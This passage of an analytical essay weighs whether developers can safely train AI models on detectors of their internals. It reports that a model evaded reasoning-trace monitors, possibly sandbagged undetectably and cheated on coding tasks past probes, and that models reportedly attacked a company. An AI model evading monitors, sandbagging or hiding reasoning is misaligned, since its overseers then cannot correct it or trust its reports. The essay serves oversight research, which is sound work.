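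Kahn (2026) collected experts' reactions in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on reasoning traces to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other developers copying the technique and extending it until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

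Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring traces. OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Under the EU's code of practice, developers report this to the EU's AI Office.

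OpenAI's system card confirmed that Astra was less monitorable than earlier models, whatever the cause. In some tests, mostly ones where researchers had told it to avoid detection, the model could evade monitors that read only its reasoning trace. OpenAI also concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it secretly sandbagged.

Other results were more reassuring. When Astra had to solve an unrelated mathematics problem during other work, a monitor that saw both its trace and its actions always noticed. In its safety overview, OpenAI says it has seen no evidence that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text. It also says the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Evasion may therefore be a risk mostly on tasks that need little reasoning.

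OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability, and denies that recurrent depth or direct pressure on the trace caused it. Its November study supports the capability explanation, since better base models do more without a trace. But the study also found that some architectural changes have the same effect, and OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's design for outsiders to separate the two causes. If OpenAI is right, the prospects for monitoring are worse, because a developer can give up recurrent depth more easily than making better models.

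Pachocki (2026) accepted much of this in *An Alien Mind* a few days after the dispute began, writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring traces was steadily diminishing. The company is now investigating whether it can reverse the rise in controllability in future training runs. It is also working on monitors that read activations, and on training that encourages monitorable traces without creating an incentive to obfuscate.

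## When is it legitimate to condition payoffs on internals?

OpenAI's plan to monitor activations as well as traces makes it more important to know which readings a developer can safely train on. Tools that read activations are becoming valuable. Anthropic (2026) describes a tool in which one model turns an activation into a written description and another tries to rebuild the activation from it. The tool helped audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that can detect cheating in real time and at scale.

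Training a model on a detector's output may make the detector unreliable, which is a safety problem. Rewarding or punishing a mind for its contents might also wrong that mind, even if the detector never failed.

### The case against training on a detector

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the safety argument in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has republished in edited form. He argued that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

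*The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025) turned this into a rule that developers should train only on an AI's final output, never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to read that method. They need the technique to detect misbehavior, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't determine how much of each effect training will have, and the rule depends on the proportions. Suppose ordinary training produces a misbehaving model with probability $p$, and a detector catches a share $d$ of such models. One developer only audits, discarding each model that the detector catches and training another until one passes. If there are no false alarms, the released model misbehaves with probability

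$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

A second developer trains on the detector. This corrects a share $f$ of the models that would have misbehaved and teaches the rest to pass, so the released model misbehaves with probability $p(1-f)$. The second developer ends up with the safer model only if

$$f > \frac{d(1-p)}{1-pd}.$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of misbehaving models. If 20% of models misbehave, training has to correct 88% of those to do better than auditing. That threshold falls to 47% if 90% of models misbehave, and to 8% if 99% do. Auditing works badly in the last case because good models are so rare that about 91% of the models that pass are misbehaving ones the detector missed.

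The rule is therefore most convincing when ordinary training usually goes well. It is less convincing in cases like Wong and colleagues' hard programming problems, where the model cheated in every unmonitored run. But a developer who audits there at least learns that most of its models misbehave, which is a good reason to release none of them, while a developer who trained on the detector sees only clean readings.

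### Is every training signal a proxy?

Nanda's main reply, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, is that all training optimises an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. Developers already train on behaviour, which a model can also fake. Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals, and thinks whether the two should be treated differently depends on facts that researchers have yet to establish. Some goals, such as behaving well for reasons other than being watched, may also be much easier to specify with internals.

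A commenter on the post answers that a developer who trains on behaviour can still inspect its causes, first in the reasoning trace and then in the activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the bad readings disappear, there is nothing further back to inspect. A reply in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum discussion from February 2026, likewise warns that the training pressure moves into whatever parts of the model nobody understands.

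This is a good reason to treat internals differently, but it assumes that training against one measure of internals makes all the others unreliable. Nanda disputes that, arguing that a nonlinear probe may still work after training defeats a linear one. Even if training defeats all probes, it may not affect a more powerful tool such as an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). A probe for a different concept might also survive.

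Another commenter notes that developers have long used something close to a probe, since a typical reward model is a language model with a linear function on its last layer, and nothing terrible seems to have happened to interpretability as a result. But that function is normally applied to the reward model's own activations as it processes the trained model's text. The comparison is therefore less reassuring, because the reward model is more like a probe on a frozen copy than a probe on the model in training.

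Nanda also doubted that there was much to lose. When the post appeared in early 2026, no lie detector seemed trustworthy to Nanda, and the uses of interpretability in Anthropic's safety reports looked experimental. That doubt has since weakened. Besides the tools from Anthropic and Goodfire, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that reading individual neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. The more often internals reveal something that behavioural tests miss, the more a developer has to lose by training on them.

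The purpose of the training may matter too. Nanda would worry less about a developer who used internals to make a model write tidier code or adapt to a user's culture. Neither goal rewards the model for looking honest when it isn't. Using internals to prevent cheating is harder to justify because a mistake could damage the detection of deception in general.

### What compassion shows

Byrnes accepts the argument against training on a detector in the obvious way, but thinks the human brain does something similar and gets useful results. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. Something in the brain must therefore turn that belief into a reward or a penalty, and the belief is a pattern of activity in a network that learned its own way of representing the world.

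In Byrnes's account, this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. Beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong, while desires, which score each thought or plan as good or bad, change in response to reward. If the thought of a friend in pain brings a penalty, you come to want your friend to be well, but the penalty doesn't directly teach you to believe that your friend is fine.

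A language model stores any beliefs and desires it has in the same weights, so a penalty on a probe's reading can change both. Someone replying to Byrnes suggested applying such rewards only to the weights responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether a model has such weights. Using the probe on a frozen copy of the model achieves part of this separation, because the reward never updates the copy.

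Byrnes later added that even the brain's arrangement can go wrong. If a person or an AI happens on a deceptive plan that doesn't set off the alarm, the plan brings a reward and becomes more likely. Human compassion can fail in similar ways. For instance, people can avoid feeling bad by avoiding news of suffering, which doesn't help those who suffer.

The example refutes the claim that a reward read from internals can never produce real concern for anything. It doesn't show that such rewards are reliable, and Byrnes doesn't claim that it does. He describes the approach as worth studying and possibly unworkable. Evolution adjusted the system over a very long time, and some people still feel little compassion.

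### Does it help to leave out the gradient?

Some defenders of training on internals point out that a policy gradient doesn't directly push activations to fool a probe. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) proved this in *The Obfuscation Atlas* and trained models on programming problems with a probe penalty. Some models still learned to cheat without the probe detecting it, but stronger KL and probe penalties made honest models much more likely. With strong enough penalties, the honest models passed all the tests as often as models that had never had an incentive to cheat. This held for all four models they studied.

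*No, detached linear probes won't save us*, a forum post, objects that leaving out the gradient may only slow the problem down, because reinforcement learning is designed to optimise things without one. Even an excellent probe that misses a lie in just one of 10,000 sampled answers would probably miss some during a long training run, which samples far more answers than that. The post also argues that the experiments look good because they involved so little reinforcement learning.

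If one answer in 10,000 is an undetected lie, how much that matters depends on the reward the lie earns. Suppose each kind of answer spreads in proportion to its reward. If an undetected lie earns twice as much as the truth, it becomes as common as the truth after about 13 rounds. If it earns the same, it stays at one in 10,000 however long training lasts. So the objection is serious when lying earns more reward than honesty, and much less so when the model can get the full reward honestly.

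Commenters on the post reply that the two designs fail in different ways, and the post concedes that they can lead to different outcomes. Goodfire says its reward from a frozen copy of the model kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. That is more than a brief test, although honesty was unusually easy in that task.

### How different must a held-out detector be?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, has proposed a more permissive rule than Mowshowitz's. Whatever measure of alignment developers train on, they must hold out another and must not train on anything remotely similar to it. This allows training on internals, provided that a measure unlike the trained detector remains to test the result.

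Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, suggests in the company's essay on intentional design that developers use different tools for training and testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, while a developer can use far more compute on one thorough test before release. Goodfire might therefore train with sparse autoencoders and test with activation oracles, or with AI agents that investigate a model over a long period. McGrath admits that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, which limits how different they can be, and that all such solutions are still hypothetical.

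The benefit of a second detector depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each misses 10% of misbehaving models, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss the same model is

$$0.01 + 0.09\rho.$$

The probability that both detectors miss is 1% if their misses are independent, 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if it is 1, in which case the second detector adds nothing.

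But a correlation measured before training may not hold afterwards. Even if two detectors have different blind spots now, training on one could make both worse, as happened with Wong and colleagues' text-reading judges. The developer needs to know what share of misbehaving models the second detector catches after those models have learned to pass the first. To estimate this, the developer could train a disposable model against the first detector, on a task where they can investigate directly whether the model misbehaved, and then test the second detector on that model. This doesn't help much with kinds of misconduct that nobody knows how to verify.

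A held-out detector can also fail when nobody has used a similar detector in training. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models in an environment where hard-coding the expected test answers into a program earned the most reward. The AUC of general deception probes, trained on other kinds of examples, fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The models had become more likely to describe this kind of cheating as acceptable, so there may have been less deception to detect. A new probe trained on examples from the same task still had an AUC of 1.00, but training it required knowing what the cheating looked like.

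Some people argue that this makes activations better to train on than reasoning traces. A developer can hold out probes for different layers or train new ones afterwards, but if a plan no longer appears in the trace, no monitor of traces will find it. Training on activations also doesn't directly spoil the text that human auditors read. Others would instead train on traces and keep probes for the test. Both positions assume that training on one leaves the other mostly intact. Anwar and colleagues found that better traces also made a probe more accurate, which suggests that the two are connected, and that the connection was helpful at least in that case.

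Using the held-out detector too often turns the audit into a form of training. If the detector misses 10% of misbehaving models and a developer tries 20 variants that all misbehave, the chance that at least one passes is 88%, assuming the misses are independent.

### Who should have to prove what?

The commenter who raised the problem of what remains to be checked also thinks developers misplace the burden of proof, because they assume a useful method doesn't cause obfuscation until someone proves it does. The commenter's example is training on traces, where OpenAI had to publish a paper to argue that the practice could backfire. The commenter fears that a company will adopt a detector-based method to stop cheating without having any other detector it can trust.

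Nanda worries more that researchers will abandon promising work because of untested assumptions. If a method does cause obfuscation, Nanda expects that someone, perhaps a student, could easily demonstrate it. To condemn the method, critics would also have to show that it didn't improve behavior or that the detector it broke was important.

Nanda's argument is stronger for small research models, because researchers can throw the model away and the experiments produce the evidence that both sides want. If a company training its most capable model wrongly rejects the technique, it loses one possible way to make the model safer, but it can adopt the technique later. Wrongly accepting the technique is worse, because the company may release a dangerous model and lose the means of finding out that it is dangerous. It is therefore reasonable to expect the company to show in advance that some other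 detector still works.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. In *TheManxLoiner's Shortform*, a forum thread about Goodfire, McGrath would endorse using such techniques in a potentially risky frontier training run only with a strong solution for separating training from testing. A critic replied that research on the size of these effects would be valuable, but doubted that a company with a product to sell was the right one to do it.

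Commercial pressure makes the question less theoretical. McGrath wrote in the same thread that leading AI companies were highly unlikely to be among Goodfire's main customers, but the critic thought one of them might eventually buy Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* later reported that OpenAI had discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire. Such talks don't mean that OpenAI intends to train on internals, since Goodfire also makes tools for monitoring finished models.

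### Conditions that an auditor could check

The arguments and experiments of 2026 suggest several conditions for using internals in training. An earlier forum post, *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, proposes two more. The first is that the developer trusts the newly trained model no more than the version from before training on internals, and so runs its evaluations on that older version. The second is that the developer makes the older version as widely available as the new one.

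| Condition | What an auditor can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out a detector unlike the trained one | Whether any training run used it | Whether both fail on the same misconduct |
| Don't differentiate through the detector | The training code | Whether the model's text will mislead the detector |
| Read a frozen copy | The training code | Whether the model's text will mislead the detector |
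| Give the model a well-rewarded honest option | How often honest attempts succeed | Tasks on which nobody can recognise honesty |
| Use strong KL and detector penalties | The settings | How strong they need to be for a new model |
| Evaluate and release the older version | Whether the developer has done so | Whether its results apply to the new version |

An auditor can most easily check the conditions that concern the training code. Even these need real checks, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both trained on traces by accident. The most important conditions are the held-out detector and the honest option, which an auditor can confirm only on tasks where the truth about the model's conduct is available.

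Releasing the older version would let outsiders compare the two models, but evaluating the older version can't reveal a fault that the new training introduced. And if the training did make the model safer, the developer would have to keep a more dangerous model on the market to satisfy the condition.

### Intent in criminal law

Criminal law has made payoffs depend on internals for centuries. Criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable mental state, according to the law and policy website Just Security. A driver who deliberately kills a pedestrian commits murder, one who does so through extreme carelessness commits a lesser crime, and one who couldn't have avoided the accident commits no crime.

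This makes punishment a function $P(a, z)$ of the act $a$ and the mental state $z$. The punishment for a wrongful act can vary with the mental state. If a person has done nothing wrongful, $P(a, z) = 0$ for every $z$, however wicked the person's thoughts.

Some crimes come close to punishing thought alone. A person can be guilty of attempted murder without hurting anyone, but only after doing something towards the killing. Many American states require a "substantial step", such as lying in wait for the victim. Conspiracy requires an agreement with someone else, and often a further act to carry it out. Motive can also increase a sentence. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the US Supreme Court upheld a longer sentence for a man who had chosen his assault victim because of race. The Court held that the law was aimed at conduct, rejecting the defence's argument that it punished bigoted thought.

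A developer could follow the same principle by letting a detector's reading affect the reward only when the model has done something wrong. A model that planned to cheat would then lose more than one that made an honest mistake, and a model that considered cheating and decided against it would lose nothing. Penalties for suspect thoughts in a trace would also fall on the model that decided against cheating. The drawback is that the developer must already know the output is bad, but a detector is most useful when nobody can tell.

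Courts usually have to infer intent from what people say and do. With AI agents, they might one day examine traces or activations as well. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that progress in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinise. If they are right, courts and safety auditors share an interest in having some record of a model's reasoning that the developer hasn't trained to look innocent.

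### Why not punish thoughts?

It is hard to explain why the state shouldn't punish people for thoughts alone, even though the principle is easy to accept. An intention to kill someone seems wrong even before anyone acts on it, and it makes a killing more likely. In *Why Is It Wrong to Punish Thought?* (2018), the legal philosopher Gabriel Mendlow finds the usual explanations inadequate and offers one based on two principles.

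Mendlow argues from two principles that the state may not punish a mere intention. The first is a right of mental integrity, which protects people from direct and forcible manipulation of their minds. The second, which Mendlow calls the Enforceability Constraint, is that the state may punish a type of wrongdoing only if it would also be entitled to stop that wrongdoing by direct force. Police officers may seize a burglar's arm to prevent a burglary, so the constraint allows the state to punish burglary. They may not forcibly remove the intention to burgle from someone's brain, even with a device that can do it, so the state may not punish the intention.

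International law protects thought more strongly than action. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1966, gives everyone the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Governments may restrict how people manifest a religion or belief, for reasons such as public safety, but they may not restrict people's freedom to hold one. They also cannot suspend the article in an emergency. The UN's Human Rights Committee said in 1993 that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts.

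The United States also bars most private employers, under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, from asking workers or applicants to take a lie detector test, or punishing them for refusing one or for the result. The act exempts government employers and some tests by security and drug companies. It also lets an employer test a worker whom it reasonably suspects of involvement in a theft or similar loss, but the employer needs further evidence before dismissing anyone. In most of the tests that private employers may give, examiners may not ask about religion, politics, opinions on race, sexual behaviour or union membership.

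### Which objections could apply to a trained system?

These rules respond to several worries, and a better detector would remove only some of them. The simplest worry is that the detector will implicate innocent people, which a perfect detector would never do. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered a group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also implicate almost 1,600 innocent people.

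Errors in reading a model's internals matter whether or not the model has moral status. If a developer penalises honest answers because a probe misreads them, the model may learn to avoid honest answers. The further objection, that a false accusation is unfair to the model, applies only if the model can be wronged.

Privacy is a separate objection, and it gets stronger as measurements of internals become more accurate. The ban on asking employees about their politics during polygraph tests would matter just as much if polygraphs never made a mistake. In *Is There a Tension between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) include surveillance among the safety measures that would raise ethical questions if used on humans or other animals. They conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between making AI safe and treating it well. But it is far from clear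 whether an AI system could have an interest in privacy, as opposed to an interest in avoiding suffering. Humans want privacy partly because other people can embarrass or exploit them, and that reason may not apply to an AI system.

A third objection is that people can't fully control their thoughts. On Kavka's account, you can't form an intention to drink the toxin just because someone will pay you for having it, and it seems unfair to punish someone for an intention they didn't choose. But the philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams argued in *Involuntary Sins* (1985) that people can be responsible for states such as ingratitude or unjustified anger even if they did not choose them.

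This objection fits training poorly. Punishing a person for an involuntary thought is unfair because it demands something the person can't do. A policy gradient update changes the model's weights whether or not the model could have acted differently, so it is closer to treatment than to punishment. The objection would be stronger if a finished model were penalized for its thoughts while its weights stayed fixed.

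That leaves interference, which is central to Mendlow's account. Mendlow writes about people and the state, but the argument can also be applied to AI, since training directly manipulates whatever mind a model has. If developers are entitled to change a model's weights, the Enforceability Constraint gives no reason against penalising its thoughts. If a model had a right of mental integrity, ordinary training on its behaviour would also be in question, because it too rewrites the model's dispositions from outside. Either way, a reward read from activations raises no special problem.

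The deeper dispute is therefore about whether it is legitimate to shape a mind at all. Steve Petersen (2012), in *Designing People to Serve*, argues that creating artificial people who want to serve us need not wrong them, because they would be doing what they most want and nobody would have overridden any earlier wishes. Adam Bales (2025), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing such servants would violate their autonomy if they had moral status. Petersen's case seems stronger for the start of training, when a network has no settled preferences to override, than for later changes to a system that already has some, particularly if the system objects.

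Many people see no moral problem here, for good reasons. Joanna Bryson's *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) argues that robots are tools people design and own, and that we should avoid building any to which we would owe obligations. If a language model has no experiences or interests, reading or changing its activations violates nobody's privacy or integrity. Neither Article 18, which is part of a human rights treaty, nor the polygraph act gives a model any rights. Training only on outputs would not leave a model free to form its own character either, because it also shapes the model's internals.

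People who take the possibility of AI welfare seriously could object more strongly to some uses of training on internals than to others, without rejecting it entirely. Penalising a model's signs of distress, for example, might remove the signs and leave the distress, if there is any. A developer who had trained the model to look good on every available measure of distress would have no way to tell whether it was suffering, so concern for welfare is also a reason to keep a held-out detector.
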